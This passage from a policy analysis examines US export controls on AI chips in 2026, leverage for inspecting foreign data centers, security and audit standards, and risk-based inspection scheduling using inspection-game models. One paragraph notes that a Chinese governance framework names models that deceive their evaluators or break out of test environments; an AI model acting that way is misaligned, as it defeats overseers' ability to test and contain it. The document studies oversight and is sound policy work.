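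In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from two restricted groups to a favored one and set up a system for approving individual recipients of AI chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The Emirati government and certain companies could now receive the chips without a license. BIS still has to approve each recipient by name, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out, so the change was narrower than press reports suggested. BIS can threaten to withdraw its approval, which gives it some influence over a recipient after the chips arrive.

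BIS attributed the change to the two countries' military partnership and the Emirates' commitment to prevent diversion and misuse of American technology. It also noted that the Emirates had reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The announcement did not mention inspections. A supplier that wants investment and military support from a host may use much of its bargaining power to get them, leaving less for securing access to data centers.

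The administration also considered going back to general conditions for large buyers. In March 2026, news outlets reported a draft rule that would have tied large chip orders to assurances from the host government and to site visits. The reports differed on how many chips would have triggered each set of conditions. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS published the current rule on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect that day even though the agency is still collecting comments. It mainly targets chip rentals. In 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly say whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rented. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand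 then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centers in the region supplied compute to Chinese customers.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows, or has reason to know, that its chips are going to a data center that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP (about 760 H100s) to or for companies headquartered in restricted countries. These are China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. Only the compute these customers get counts toward the threshold, so a very large data center with no such customers does not trigger it. The law firms' wording leaves some doubt about whether an operator must add up the compute of several unrelated Chinese customers, because Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced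 AI Chips* (2026) refers to a single company and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) refers to companies.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between buildings, because the rule adds up compute across linked data centers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites connected so that they operate as a single pool. If a company rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s in each of two buildings, each group has about 7.9 million TPP, and neither exceeds the threshold alone. If the buildings are linked, the total is about 15.8 million and the rule applies. Compute rented by a customer in an unrestricted country also counts if that customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

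The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data center starts renting more than the threshold amount to a restricted customer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a license even if it had no part in the original export. Operators already above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get one. BIS cannot switch off or collect the chips, but according to Legal 500, operators that miss the deadline face "future export restrictions".

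The companies that sell the chips do much of the checking. A supplier must obtain information about how the data center screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the operator does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. An operator that keeps its customer list private may therefore be unable to get the chips.

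Shipments of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a license, whoever the data center's customers are, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Recipients that are based in the United States or have an ultimate parent there are exempt, but the exporter must report these shipments to BIS monthly. BIS decides other license applications case by case and considers how well the country controls exports and cooperates with American enforcement, which gives host governments a reason to help. The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight also lists a new license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved recipients.

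BIS has warned governments as well as companies that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of export controls, and that it may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower export status. It is uncertain whether Washington would do this to a close partner, but the warning at least makes the host government's conduct one of the conditions for US exports.

Other duties produce records that an inspector could use later. Suppliers that ship without a license must tell the recipient in writing that a later change of use may require one, and keep a record of the notice. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, if the supplier reports the customer, the amount of compute and the checks it made. Katten advises companies to confirm this exemption before relying on it, because the rule's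 introduction suggests that operators of these systems will need a license after 90 days.

The rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule and the data center Validated End-User program, including the program's six-monthly reports and on-site reviews. As far as the published summaries show, the new rule does not provide for site visits. Katten's account of companies' obligations lists customer checks, notices, reports and licenses, but no duty to admit American officials. BIS can still make a visit a condition of an individual license, and the new requirements for the five countries will give it more opportunities to do so. In most of Europe, a data center with ordinary customers needs no license, so BIS cannot require a visit this way.

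The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It also notes that BIS had supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now says the 2023 rule already covered chips when a Chinese company was the buyer or used more than half of the data center's compute remotely, and it encourages violators to report themselves. If a court rejected BIS's authority over rented compute, suppliers would have less reason to demand customer lists, and BIS would lose information that it now expects to get without site visits.

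### When the supplier's leverage runs out

Chip suppliers, like uranium suppliers, lose leverage after delivery, especially over an operator that already has all the chips its site can hold or can buy good enough ones from a Chinese manufacturer. But chips become outdated within a few years, so an operator that wants to stay competitive has to return to the supplier for the next generation.

BIS has had more leverage over some chip factories in China. In August 2025 it ended the license-free treatment of a few foreign-owned factories under the older Validated End-User program and gave them 120 days to obtain licenses. It said it intended to let them keep operating, but not expand or upgrade. A factory needs a steady supply of parts and technology, so refusing a license can hurt it long after the main machines arrive. A data center also needs spare parts and software updates, but its chips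 can keep working for some time without new shipments. A supplier can partly make up for this weaker leverage by delivering the chips in batches and holding back each batch until inspectors have checked the previous one. The buyer will probably ask for a lower price or a guaranteed delivery date in return.

Frequent policy changes also weaken the supplier's position. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the United States introduced on-site reviews for data centers, reorganized the program, stopped enforcing the new version and then abolished the program. An operator has little reason to build its security and record-keeping around inspections that may soon disappear. A written agreement with the host government might last longer than an export rule, because both sides would normally have to agree to change it.

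Local law can stop an operator from cooperating even when the operator wants the chips. China's Data Security Law forbids organizations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A 1968 French law restricts disclosing commercial and technical information for use in foreign proceedings. Lawyers call such measures blocking laws. Secrecy rules can have the same effect if a data center serves the host's army or intelligence services. The 2024 program made some allowance for this by requiring a customer list only "absent a legal prohibition or other such exceptional circumstances". The presumption in the 2026 rule applies whether the operator cannot or will not provide the information. This keeps operators from using local law as an easy excuse, but it also penalizes those that are obeying the law of the country they work in. The practical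 solution is for the host government to authorize the disclosure, which is how the PCAOB eventually got its working papers in China.

A supplier that does not expect access to a foreign site can still carry out some checks before the goods leave. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licenses for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. An independent laboratory must first test the product in the United States, so the testing needs no permission from Beijing. The Chinese buyer must also have export compliance procedures that include customer screening. The testing can confirm which chip is being sold, but not who uses it a year later.

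### What a state without chips could use

Most governments that worry about foreign AI sites do not supply the chips, but some control another input. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and South Korean firms make much of the specialized memory that AI chips need. But these companies sell to chip manufacturers rather than data centers, so their governments would have to pass any inspection condition through several other companies, most of them in other countries.

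Control over access to a large market is a more realistic source of leverage. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model to evaluate it, wherever the company trained it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The right of access covers the model, which may be what the Commission most wants to examine, but not the building where the chips are.

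The Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law on the technology that banks use, allows European supervisors to inspect premises outside the Union that a critical technology supplier uses to serve European financial firms. They may do so only if the supplier consents and the host country's authority, once notified, does not object. So even the EU, with its large market, still needs consent. But a supplier that refuses risks losing business, since national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of its services. A similar law for AI would work best on cloud companies with many European customers and hardly at all on a site that trains models for a foreign government.

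Governments can also ask for access as customers or investors. A ministry that rents compute abroad can insist on audit rights in the contract. Katten recommends that data center owners write audit, suspension and termination rights into their agreements, and that lenders add export-control checks and default triggers to their loans. A state investment fund or development bank could likewise ask for visits by an independent auditor. Here too, a government has the most leverage before it pays out the money, although releasing a loan in stages preserves some of that leverage.

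A country with none of these advantages can ask a chip supplier to share its findings or to bring one of the country's experts on a visit. The host would have to agree to the extra visitor, and the supplier would choose the sites based on its own concerns. American export officials mainly want to know whether chips have reached China, while a neighboring country might care more about how the operator tests its models.

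## Which shared standards could inspectors check against?

Inspectors who get into a data center also need a shared standard to check it against. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. But as of December 2026, no government appears to inspect AI sites in other countries against any of them.

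### What makes a standard inspectable

Inspectors can work with a standard if it states a requirement, the evidence that would show a site meets it, and a rule for grading shortfalls. Many AI standards state only the requirement, so the inspector and the operator can argue about what counts as evidence and how serious a shortfall is. The same problem can arise in nuclear inspections, where a reactor supervisor told American visitors that the IAEA's guidelines were open to interpretation.

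Physical access to the chips is a good example. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, from the American research organization, tells operators to control access with badge and biometric systems, guards and surveillance. An inspector can see whether a site has these things, but not how many unwatched doors would make it fail. An earlier study, RAND (2024), is more specific. For a site that should withstand criminal gangs and disloyal employees, it lists guards or locks at all times, frequent sweeps for intruders and routine searches for unauthorized devices. "Frequent" and "routine" still need numbers. Two states could turn the requirement into a checklist like this one, in which the intervals and grades are only examples:

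| Requirement | Evidence | Grade of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Guards or locks protect every entrance to the chip halls at all times | The inspector tries each door, including loading bays, and reads last month's guard rosters | Unlocked and unwatched door: major. Gap in the roster with the doors locked: minor |
| Only people on a current list can enter | The inspector compares active badges with staff and contractor records | Former employee's badge still works: minor. Someone has used it since: major |
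| The operator logs every entry | The inspector compares a week of log entries with video | Missing entry: minor. Deleted or altered entry: critical |
| Staff search the halls for unauthorized devices every month | The inspector reads the search records and questions the staff who signed them | One missed month: minor. Three in a row: major |

The states would also need a rule for passing or failing the whole site, such as failure after one critical or two major shortfalls, and a deadline for repairs. Averaging the grades would be a mistake because, as RAND's 2024 study warns, spending more on one kind of defense does not make up for a gap in another. Excellent encryption should not allow a site with an open loading bay to pass.

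### Standards for sites

Site standards cover a building and the people who run it, while model standards cover a model wherever it runs. Meeting one kind does not ensure meeting the other, since a well-guarded data center can run a model that nobody has tested. Different parties often hold the evidence for each, too. The operator has the door logs, but the developer who rents the chips has the test results, perhaps in a third country. A government that fears theft or diversion mainly needs a site standard, while one that fears what a model can do needs a model standard as well.

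The most detailed candidate for sites is the set of five security levels in RAND's 2024 study, which concerns the theft of model weights. Each level names the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state hacking groups.
- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

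Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. An SL2 site should have guards and a visitor log. An SL4 site also bans devices near the machines that hold the weights, and its hardware limits how fast data can leave. At SL5, nobody enters without supervision.

RAND based its security levels, SL1 to SL5, on interviews with about 30 experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. An operator who fails an SL4 inspection could therefore find a respected expert to dispute the result. SL2 or SL3 would be a safer starting point for two states new to such inspections.

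The study describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and no government appears to have adopted them for foreign sites. They also rely on American rules, for which a foreign host would need substitutes. SL3 calls for a US standard for protecting sensitive government information or an equivalent, SL4 for the strictest US security baseline for government cloud services, and SL5 for protection equal to that of top-secret material. The levels are also of little use at a site that runs only models whose weights anyone can download, because guarding one copy would be pointless, though inspectors would still want to check the chips.

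RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* later set out a design for SL5 deployment sites that relies on proven technology, including devices that let data flow in only one direction. Such a site would have limited connections and fixed software, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Few commercial operators could work within those limits.

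The US government is writing its own guidance. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines threats to the computers, networks and storage in an AI data center and makes basic recommendations. NIST intends it as groundwork for later guidelines. The draft leaves the perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a separate project, so it would not help an inspector assess a site's physical security. Until a standard for AI sites exists, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* suggests starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and recording where AI hardware needs something different. This could work quickly for American companies abroad, many of which already know those controls, but a host government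 might be less willing to accept another country's federal rules.

### Standards for models and their developers

The European Union has gone furthest in applying a written standard to AI from abroad. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can show they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, developers who sign the code's safety chapter commit to assessing and reducing serious risks, protecting the model and reporting serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still comply with the Act. The Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for the physical infrastructure of the most capable models, wherever it is located, but the European Commission has a right of access only to the model, not to that infrastructure.

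Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report that experts disagree about how far the code will shape practice outside Europe. Some expect developers to supply full documentation in Europe and much less elsewhere, because paperwork is cheap to change for each market. Others argue that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much. If the second group is right, a data center in Asia may already run models that meet the code. An inspector there could then ask for the paperwork the developer has prepared for EU regulators, although the developer would have no duty to hand it over.

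China's candidate is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from TC260, a technical committee that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's most influential AI standards body. The previous version, from September 2025, added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. An inspector needs a way to grade an operator's failure to control a risk, which is different from grading the risk itself. Version 3.0 names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express in September 2026 that the framework is guidance and gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to follow a training run.

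China's binding rules are in other documents, chiefly its Interim Measures for generative AI services. These let Chinese regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but the duties fall on companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a site that trains models only for internal use could be exempt. Neither the framework nor the Interim Measures contains a standard that Beijing has agreed to let foreign governments apply. The framework could still help two governments agree on a list of risks, since American developers worry about several of the same ones. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Chinese and foreign experts wrote together, calls for coordinated verification so that outsiders can check and compare safety commitments.

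International management-system standards are the most widely accepted. They require an organization to identify its risks, make someone responsible for each, audit its own work and correct what goes wrong. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI. Both American and Chinese standards bodies belong to the International Organization for Standardization, so neither country would have to accept a standard written by the other. Accredited private firms already certify companies against both standards.

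An ISO certificate shows that a company has a process, but gives much less evidence about the result. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so an inspector has to check that the data center is among them. A government could sensibly require ISO certification for entry to a program, then inspect the doors, chips and logs against a more specific standard.

### How sure the inspectors are

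One inspector may report that a site meets SL3 after reading the operator's summary, and another after spending a month with its logs and staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for describing how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at the whole organization. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible.

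These levels measure the audit, so they cannot replace a standard for the site. But two states could combine them with such a standard, for instance by requiring SL3 security and AAL-2 confidence in the finding. They would have to adapt the scheme first, because Brundage and colleagues designed it for AI companies. Its audits cover misuse of models, unintended behavior, information security and social harms such as addiction, and they examine how a company makes decisions as well as its hardware and software. Much of the evidence for these audits is at company headquarters. No government appears to have adopted the levels for sites abroad.

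Two of the paper's other ideas would transfer more easily. The first is that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and the finding lapses when those conditions change. For a data center, the trigger could be a new operator, a large delivery of chips or a switch from inference to training. For a similar reason, Guo and Tomlinson argue in the NIST draft that operators need automatic logs, because AI systems change constantly and a traditional audit covers only one point in time. The paper's second idea is to give companies a chance to correct factual errors before publication, without influence over the conclusions. That would matter even more when the auditor answers to a foreign government.

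### Certifying countries instead of sites

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose checking the host country's regulatory system instead of each company. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that had put them into law and could enforce them. Member states would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting chips and other inputs to those countries.

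In one version, a certified country would have to license three things separately: models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train large models, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data center operators would have to account for the chips they bought, protect models from attack and report customers who were training frontier models. They could not rent compute to unlicensed developers. Site standards and model standards would be separate, but one national regulator would be responsible for both.

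Trager and colleagues prefer national regulators partly because international inspectors at the leading companies might learn secrets and spread them. They also suggest requiring countries to impose the trade restrictions in order to be certified themselves. Punishing a country usually takes a political decision that each government would rather leave to others. Under this rule, the punishment would follow automatically unless governments agreed to stop it. However, the system could collapse if one large market left. The import ban would also be hard to apply, since a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer in an uncertified country used AI to design a pump.

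The proposal assumes an international certifier, which does not exist. Trager and colleagues note that a state can also judge other countries itself, without a treaty, as the United States does in aviation. A large importer or chip supplier could start next year, using a standard of its own choosing. But a host country might pass the US assessment and fail the EU's, and would have to prepare for both. A small country's refusal to approve a host would have little effect. Governments would also be tempted to go easy on allies and use failing grades against rivals. Trager and colleagues add that separate national programs could weaken an international certifier by making its approval less valuable. That would justify caution if such a body were close to existing, but otherwise it is a poor reason to wait.

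### Identical rules, equivalence and mutual recognition

A state that judges for itself must decide how closely the host's system has to match its own. Suppose the inspecting state requires data centers to keep entry logs for 12 months. If the rules must be identical, the host must also require 12 months. Under equivalence, the host might require only 6 months of logs but add continuous video, and the inspecting state accepts that this serves the same purpose. Mutual recognition concerns who does the checking. The host's inspectors read the logs and the inspecting state accepts their report, and the host accepts the inspecting state's reports in return.

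Identical rules are the easiest to inspect against because one checklist works everywhere, but they are slow to negotiate. Both governments also have to agree on every update, which is a serious problem in a field that changes every few months. Equivalence lets each country keep its own law, but it needs a minimum standard to measure against. China's aviation law, for example, accepts foreign aircraft and crew certificates if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. AI has no such minimum yet, so two states would have to write one, perhaps starting with a short list for physical security and chip records. Mutual recognition requires more trust than either identical rules or equivalence.

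Recognizing other countries' inspections may reward lax regulators. If every host's inspection reports are accepted equally abroad, companies will build where inspections are least strict, and governments that want the investment will have a reason to keep them lax. The usual remedy is to audit the inspectors, and Trager and colleagues describe several industries that do this. In forestry, more than 40 organizations certify that wood comes from responsibly managed forests, and another body checks the certifiers. The International Electrotechnical Commission has testing bodies review one another and, in return, bars countries from repeating tests that another member has done. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

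For data centers, the inspecting state could accompany the host's inspectors on some visits and repeat others. Suppose a host has 20 sites and its inspectors have wrongly passed 5. If the inspecting state picks 4 sites at random, it has about a 72 percent chance of visiting at least one of those 5. If the host has wrongly passed only 2, the chance falls to about 37 percent. A few repeat visits can therefore expose a careless regulator but will often miss an occasional favor to one company. Repeat visits also require the host to let foreign officials in, so recognition reduces the need for access but does not remove it.

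Many countries do not yet have much AI oversight for others to recognize. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI could act on what they found. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them better at setting up institutions than at verifying compliance. Recognition could begin with site security, where a host needs people who can check locks, logs and chip records. It could extend to model testing once regulators have the powers and staff to do it.

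## How should a state choose which sites to visit?

Even with access and a standard, inspectors can't visit every site. Risk-based inspection chooses among sites by considering both how likely a violation is and how much harm it could cause. Equal rotation would be simpler, but it would send a team to a building with 500 chips as often as to one with 500,000. Guidance from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, combines likelihood and harm, and warns against confusing high risk with a high likelihood of violation. A careless operator with a few hundred chips may be almost certain to break a rule and still pose less risk than a careful one with a frontier training cluster.

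The OECD also wants the law to allow inspectors to be selective. For sites abroad, that permission belongs in the export license or the agreement with the host. Otherwise an operator who gets four visits while a competitor gets none can complain of unfair treatment.

### Building the register

A state can choose only among sites it knows about, so it needs a register of them. A useful entry lists the site's location, owner, operator, chips, total TPP, power connection and main customers, and the date when someone last confirmed each detail.

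A state that supplies chips can start from its export records. Other governments have customs data, building permits, satellite images and operators' declarations. Comparing these sources produces leads. If 100,000 AI chips have entered a country and its declared sites account for 85,000, the other 15,000 may be in storage, in another country or at an undeclared site. Wasil and colleagues suggest watching for surges in chip imports and having banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware.

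Public research can produce a partial register of sites without the operators' help. Epoch AI covers 96 sites, from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, these held an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Many sites under 100 megawatts are missing. Epoch AI also often cannot tell who rents the chips, which is what an export inspector most wants to know.

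Reporting is incomplete even when the law requires it. In the European Union, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report every year, according to EUDCA, the industry's European association. That is enough power for a few hundred H100s, so the rule should cover any site large enough to cross the American threshold for rented compute. But IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* reports that only about 770 facilities took part, roughly 36 percent of those eligible. In the Netherlands, Uptime Institute (2025) found that 27 percent of the reporting facilities, with 48 percent of the reported floor space, did not give their total and computing energy use. Confidentiality concerns then compromised the second round of reporting, according to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026). A foreign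 government that also asks for customer names should expect more resistance, unless the operator needs chips from that government's country.

### Scoring the sites

The inspectorate then scores each site for possible harm and for likelihood of violation. Six inputs seem practical for AI:

| Input | What it indicates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Total TPP | Harm: how large a model the site could train, or how many users it could serve | An operator can divide one cluster among several buildings or companies |
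| Customer ownership | Likelihood: whether a barred company may be renting the chips | A shell company can hide the real customer |
| Past findings | Likelihood: whether the operator has broken rules before | A site that nobody has visited has a clean record |
| Export history | Likelihood: late, missing or rerouted shipments | A new dealer has no history |
| Security of the host country | Both: exposure to theft, sabotage and government pressure | Officials may rate friendly countries too kindly |
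| Declared against observed power use | Likelihood: too much power suggests undeclared chips, too little suggests that chips have left | Outside estimates are rough |

Total processing performance (TPP) is the easiest input to use. The draft export rule that the US government withdrew in March 2026 also relied on size, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Its three tiers covered fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, 1,000 to 200,000, and more than 200,000. Such limits go out of date quickly. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and at that pace it would grow about 35-fold in three years. An inspectorate that never raises its limits will end up with most of its sites in the top tier.

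Epoch AI thinks that 80 percent of its estimates of a site's computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If an operator declares 20 megawatts and the estimate is 26, the difference may just be estimation error. An estimate of 40 would justify a call to the operator. Inspectors also have to compare the declared capacity with an estimate of capacity rather than of actual power use, because the average site draws only 60 to 80 percent of its capacity.

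Suppose the inspectorate rates harm and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A huge, well-run site (5 × 1) and a small, dubious one (1 × 5) both score 5, but the large site needs a thorough security inspection and the small one needs a chip count. Both ratings are therefore worth keeping on file, with the product used only for ranking.

The likelihood of cheating also depends on the inspectorate's own choices. An operator who works out that a low score means no visits has more reason to cheat. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), inspectors should put more effort into sites where operators gain more from cheating, but violations will also concentrate there. Finding many violations at the most heavily inspected sites therefore doesn't mean that the inspections have failed.

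### An illustrative year

In a hypothetical example, a register lists 120 sites, and the inspectorate can make 40 planned visits a year. It visits every large site twice and chooses among the others at random within each class.

| Class | Sites | Visits a year | Chance of a visit in one year | Chance of a visit in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 20 | 100% (two visits) | 100% |
| Medium | 30 | 15 | 50% | 87.5% |
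| Small | 80 | 5 | 6.25% | About 18% |

The three-year figures assume a fresh draw every year. A medium site has a 12.5 percent chance of not being drawn in three years (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). For a small site, the chance is about 82 percent (0.9375 × 0.9375 × 0.9375). The inspectorate can weight the draw so that a medium site with suspicious customers has a better than even chance of a visit.

Random visits give every registered site some chance of inspection, and they test the scores. If inspectors go only where they expect trouble, they can't learn how common violations are elsewhere, a problem the American nuclear visits also had. But five visits a year provide little evidence. If inspectors catch 80 percent of violations, about a fifth of the small sites could still be breaking the rules after 15 clean visits over three years.

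Tips and anomalies need their own visits, perhaps eight on top of the 40, or a surge of them could use up the year's random visits. The OECD advises keeping visits of this kind to a minority and not answering every complaint with an inspection. A competitor may have sent the tip, so officials should first consider how credible it is, how serious the alleged violation is and what they know about the site. Routine records can also prompt visits. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that logistics companies report chip consignments that don't arrive on time, so that BIS can make spot checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes cheap remote location checks, followed by an in-person visit when a result looks wrong. Random visits also give informants some protection, because the operator can't tell whether a visit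 was random or prompted by a tip.

### When the odds are high enough to deter

Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and a party that may gain by breaking the rules. In the simplest version, cheating doesn't pay if

chance of a visit × chance of detection on a visit × loss if caught > gain from cheating.

A small site in the example has a 6.25 percent chance of a visit in a year. If inspectors detect 80 percent of violations at the sites they visit, a violator has a 5 percent chance of getting caught that year, so the loss from getting caught must exceed 20 times the gain to deter the violation. For an illegal rental contract worth $5 million, that means a loss of more than $100 million. At a medium site, where the chance of getting caught is 40 percent, the loss must exceed $12.5 million. FindLaw traces a similar calculation, in which the fine equals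 the harm divided by the chance of detection, to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

The loss here includes any gain the operator has to give up. Avenhaus counts the gain only when the cheating goes undetected and treats the punishment separately, so the punishment has to exceed 19 times the gain. Either way, the operator must have that much to lose. Losing access to the next generation of chips could ruin a large cloud company, but a shell company set up for one deal risks little more than the deal.

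How long a violation stays visible also matters, so the same schedule deters chip diversion much better than brief misuse. Chips removed from a small site will still be missing when inspectors come in the second or third year. The chance of detection over three years is about 14 percent, so a loss of about seven times the gain is enough to deter removal. A forbidden training job may last three months. The chance of a visit in that time is about 1.6 percent, so the loss must exceed 80 times the gain unless the job leaves traces that inspectors can find later.

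The condition also helps to compare schedules. If the inspectorate gave up the second visit to each large site, it could make 15 visits to small sites instead of 5. The required loss at small sites would then fall from 20 times the gain to just under 7 times. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much worse a violation would be at a large site than at a small one.

Heavy penalties may not make up for infrequent inspections, even though raising penalties looks cheaper than hiring inspectors. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a maximum penalty with minimal detection effort deters best. Spengler notes that George Tsebelis later disputed this for cases where the inspector also responds to incentives. Officials who trust a high penalty to deter cheating may inspect less, which makes cheating attractive again. In the basic game that *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes,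 some inspection and some violation both persist. Operators abroad also discount penalties they don't believe the state will impose. A government that would hesitate to cut off an ally's largest data center can't count on the full legal penalty to deter anyone.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. Avenhaus shows that the possibility of wrongful accusations makes compliance less attractive, since an honest operator may also suffer. If a rack count appears wrong, inspectors should therefore recount before the state imposes a sanction.

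### Notice or surprise

If advance notice cut a visit's chance of detecting a violation from 80 to 40 percent, the loss needed to deter a small site would double to 40 times the gain. Such a drop is plausible for chip counts because notice gives smugglers time to install non-working replica servers. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes how smugglers can pass audits with these replicas while the real chips are elsewhere.

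Advance notice still helps ensure that the right staff and records are available, as it did for the FDA, and it lets the operator shield other customers' data. Inspectors can read contracts and interview managers by appointment, but they should count chips unannounced. As a compromise, the inspecting state could tell the host government which week a team will arrive and name the site only after the team has landed. Visas and hotel bookings may still reveal the visit in advance. Avenhaus mentions a similar problem on Munich's public transport, where habitual fare dodgers often recognize the ticket inspectors before a check begins.

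A fixed number of visits also tells a site when it won't be inspected. In the example, a large site that has had its second visit in May knows that it won't have another until January. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies this situation, with few inspections, many periods and a site that counts the visits. When one inspection and *n* months remain, the inspector's best strategy is to use it this month with probability 1/(*n* + *b*), where *b* is the penalty for being caught as a multiple of the gain from cheating. With 11 months left and a penalty equal to the gain, that is 1 in 12. The inspector does even better by committing to the random schedule in advance, because the site then obeys the rules until the inspections run out and cheats only after that.

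An inspectorate should probably announce the odds of a visit but not the dates, and never let an operator know that its visits for the year are over. With twenty visits a year for ten large sites, it could guarantee each site one visit and assign the other ten by random draw, with all ten sites in every draw, including those it has just visited. Each site would average two visits a year, but a site inspected twice by May could get a third in June.

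The inspectorate must also decide how much effort to put into each visit. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) finds that this depends on how the chance of detection rises with effort. If the first day finds most violations, as it may with a chip count, it makes sense to spread the effort over many sites. If a short visit finds almost nothing and each extra day adds more than the last, as may happen when searching computing logs, the inspectorate should concentrate on one site, chosen at random.

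### How selection goes wrong

Operators will try to lower their scores. Splitting a medium site into two small ones, for example, cuts the yearly chance of at least one visit from 50 percent to about 12 percent. The remedy is to score linked sites together, as the US rule of November 2026 does for rented compute. The OECD recommends openness about risk criteria, which makes selection look fairer but also shows operators what to change. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the inputs but keep their exact weights private. A good record should reduce visits, but not below a set minimum, because an operator can behave well for a few years to avoid scrutiny later.

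An unregistered site has no chance of a planned visit, so no penalty can satisfy the deterrence condition there. Such sites may hold many chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025, and a register of declared sites would not show where those chips are running. Extra visits to known sites don't help find unregistered ones, so some staff should search for those instead.

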